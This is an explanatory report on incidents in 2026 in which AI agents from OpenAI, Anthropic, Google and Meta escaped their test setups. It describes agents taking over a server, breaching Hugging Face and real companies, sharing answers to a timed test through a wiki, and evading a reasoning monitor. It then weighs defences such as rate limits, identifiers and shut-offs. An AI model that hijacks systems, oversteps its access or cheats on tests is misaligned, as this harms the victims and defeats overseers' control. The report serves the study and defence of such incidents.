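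On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

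The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't connect the breach with its agents until 20 July, after a new alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, and then it stopped the tests. It reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

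OpenAI started containing the agents 12 days after they reached the internet. It had noticed them in June and decided to let them continue, and in July it was slow to notice them. Stopping the June test might have prevented the breach, but only if OpenAI had also found out how the agents were communicating and fixed the server properly.

Another episode went unreported for longer. From 11 May to 2 July, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a little-known German programming wiki, to share answers to a timed test. TechSpot reported that researchers catalogued 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names. That is fewer than five edits per name, so a limit on each agent would have had almost no effect. Outside researchers uncovered the activity in late August. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about it for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the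 story. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used.

### The break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. All three happened in hacking exercises provided by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic initially reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

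The models responded differently from one another to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued the attack in all four runs of its exercise. Mythos 5 concluded despite these signs that it was still in a simulation. One system that ran its malicious software belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into the company's database. An unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped.

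Anthropic first presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. In September, after rerunning the model from various points in the test, Anthropic said the decision may have been "a lucky outcome", because the model usually continued the attack. By then it had also found a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover this. Each run in the four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to intervene.

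Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in a test that Irregular ran. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. It stopped each time after identifying the systems as those of real companies. Irregular said it notified the developers concerned in late July, so Google apparently learned of the break-ins about two months later.

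Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three other companies' systems, after The Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins. Google did not think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google found no damage and didn't consider the model misaligned. Anthropic had said something similar about its own models in July, but after closer study it described their behaviour as reckless.

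Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner mistakenly gave it internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Sabin also links this case to Irregular's tests, so Meta probably learned of it from the same round of notifications.

None of the Anthropic or Google break-ins ended because the developer cut off the model. These tests deliberately left out the safeguards on released models, so they may exaggerate the danger from a customer's agent. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a separate safeguard in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Its new live monitors also caught this behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's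 conclusion that everything was simulated.

Developers need to know what a model can do, which gives them reason to test it without safeguards. The newest and most capable models can therefore be the least restricted. Internet access can be dangerous even when testers grant it deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live systems in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had intentionally given it internet access.

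### How speed and delay add up

The number of actions an agent takes before a provider cuts it off equals its hourly rate multiplied by the provider's delay in hours. That delay includes the time to notice the agent, decide what to do and revoke its access. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour and is cut off after eight hours takes 8,000 actions. Halving either the rate or the delay cuts this to 4,000, and halving both cuts it to 2,000. Rate limits lower the rate, and better detection and quicker decisions shorten the delay.

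In practice, an agent's speed affects how long providers take to stop it, because a detector may need data on many actions to distinguish a runaway agent from a busy one. Suppose it needs 2,000 actions, and staff then take six hours to decide and revoke access. At 1,000 actions an hour, the agent takes 2,000 actions before the alert and 6,000 after it. If a rate limit halves the agent's speed, the first 2,000 actions take four hours instead of two, and the agent takes 3,000 more while staff decide. The total therefore falls by less than half, from 8,000 actions to 5,000.

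Ordinary rate limits are too high to do much to stop a runaway agent. The lowest standard limit that Anthropic set for Fable 5.2 in November was 500,000 input tokens a minute. If each action used 10,000 input tokens, that limit would allow 3,000 actions an hour, plus an extra burst at the start if the token bucket was full.

A provider could tighten the limit as soon as its software flagged an agent, before anyone reviewed the case. In the same example, slowing the agent to 100 actions an hour at the first alert would limit it to 600 actions during the six-hour review instead of 6,000. If the agent turned out to be harmless, its owner would have lost some time but not the account.

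The number of actions a cut-off prevents is a poor measure of the harm it prevents. Hugging Face's investigators rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If these were spread evenly over the three days of the breach, there were about 245 an hour, and a cut-off after eight hours would have prevented nearly 90% of them. But the agents could have stolen important credentials in the first hour. Limits and quick detection are most useful against harms that grow with repetition, such as spam or a search through thousands of possible targets, and least useful against a single irreversible act.

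### Why spending caps are a poor alarm

A runaway agent will usually run up a bill, but a spending cap would have trouble catching it because legitimate use can also be very expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. A runaway agent that used another $240 a day on that researcher's account would increase the total by only 10%, and an ordinary busy day could do the same. A cap low enough to catch the agent would constantly interrupt people's work.

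Working through the night isn't suspicious either. By June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents. Normal use also changes quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent growth in researchers' use at API prices. At that pace, a typical researcher's spending would reach a cap set at four times its current level in about two months.

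Caps work better for customers who normally spend little. If an agent spent $2,400 a day, a $500 monthly cap would stop it after about five hours. Caps also work better for tasks whose usual cost is known. A user could allow an agent $2 to book a fitness class, and the agent would have to ask for permission if it tried to spend $50. OpenAI's researchers can't easily set such limits, because nobody knows in advance what an open-ended experiment should cost.

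### Malware that depends on hosted models

Some malware already makes requests to AI models while it runs, which gives providers a way to interfere with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described an experimental program called PROMPTFLUX that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. The requests used an API key written into the program. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with PROMPTFLUX while the program was still unable to compromise a victim's network.

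The same report described PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine. It queried an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen keys, to get commands for collecting documents and information about the infected computer. This was the first time Google's researchers had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. In February 2026, they reported more malware calling Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale", though that description covers much more than this kind of malware.

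A shared key is a weakness for the attacker because when the provider revokes it, every copy of the malware that uses it loses the model at once, even on machines that nobody knows are infected. How much this matters depends on what the model was doing. PROMPTSTEAL used its model to generate a few fairly standard commands that its developers could have written without AI, so losing the model would have been only an inconvenience. A program that relied on a model for every decision would stop working.

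Revoking access is harder when the malware uses its victim's account. Google found one program, QUIETVAULT, that used AI tools already installed on infected computers to search for passwords and keys. The provider would have to block the malware's request and leave the victim's account open.

These programs do what their authors intended, so they aren't runaway agents. But they show that a provider can disable software it doesn't control if the software depends on the provider's model and the provider learns which key it uses.

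### Identifying agents and sharing warnings

An agent's victims usually can't tell who is responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information that others could look up. A website that received strange requests could report the identifier to the provider, which could stop that agent and leave the customer's others running. OpenAI's existing safety identifier is similar, but it identifies an application's users, each of whom may have dozens of agents.

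Agent identifiers would help even within one company. At OpenAI, many research agents shared a single set of credentials for the internal server, which makes it harder to establish which agent did what or to cut off one without the rest. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research work in early July. But an identifier is useful only if the provider attaches it and the agent can't change it. The operator of an open-weight model could leave it out, and with stolen credentials it might point to the wrong person. Websites could also use identifiers to track what people do through their agents, so identifiers would need to hide the user's identity from everyone but the provider.

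A second proposal is a permanent channel for providers, cloud hosts and victims to exchange technical evidence about incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. If it had been able to send such details to AI companies when it announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its agents up to four days earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the breach, but OpenAI could have stopped the agents before 19 July, when they gained further control of its network.

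Disclosure has already helped companies find incidents they had missed. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic's findings probably contributed to the warnings that Irregular sent to other developers. A private channel would let companies share such warnings before they were ready to publish them, but it could also replace publication. Google had judged public disclosure unnecessary, and victims who have not detected a break-in depend on someone telling them. The channel would therefore work best if companies also had to notify victims and publish a report by a deadline.

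### Emergency shut-off and its cost

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for customers capable of training such models. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

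Such a duty would deal with only part of the delay. OpenAI already had the power to stop its tests in June, and Anthropic stopped its own on the day it found signs of trouble. A law would need to specify what evidence requires a pause and who can order one. For example, it could let any member of a security team suspend a test and require a senior colleague to approve restarting it, which would have made stopping the easier choice on 27 June.

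Abrupt cut-offs do much more harm when customers depend on the model, as banks and hospitals did on Fable 5 in June. An agent that loses its model halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new. Hospital staff who rely on AI for scheduling may have no other system ready. A general shut-off would also take tools away from people responding to the attack. Hugging Face avoided that problem by analysing its logs with an open-weight model on its own hardware.

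The disruption depends on how much the provider shuts off. Stopping one agent affects one task, revoking a key affects one application, and disabling a model affects everyone who uses it. A provider that can identify the agent rarely needs to do more than stop it. If it can't identify the agent, or if many copies are acting together, it may have to either accept a harmful delay or interrupt service for a great many users.

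Pausing an agent is often better than ending it. The provider could block its outgoing actions, save its work and ask the operator whether to continue. Software that controls machinery or payments should be able to stop safely without relying on the model, much as Anthropic's usage policy now requires a person to be able to stop a dangerous robot. These measures would make a mistaken shut-off less damaging, so staff would be less reluctant to order one. The provider still shouldn't delay a shut-off if an agent is in the middle of an attack.

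Providers could also practise by regularly stopping a small group of test agents and measuring how long each step takes, from the alert to the last refused request. They would need an accurate list of every running copy. OpenAI found the last version from the affected family nine days after it began containing the incident.
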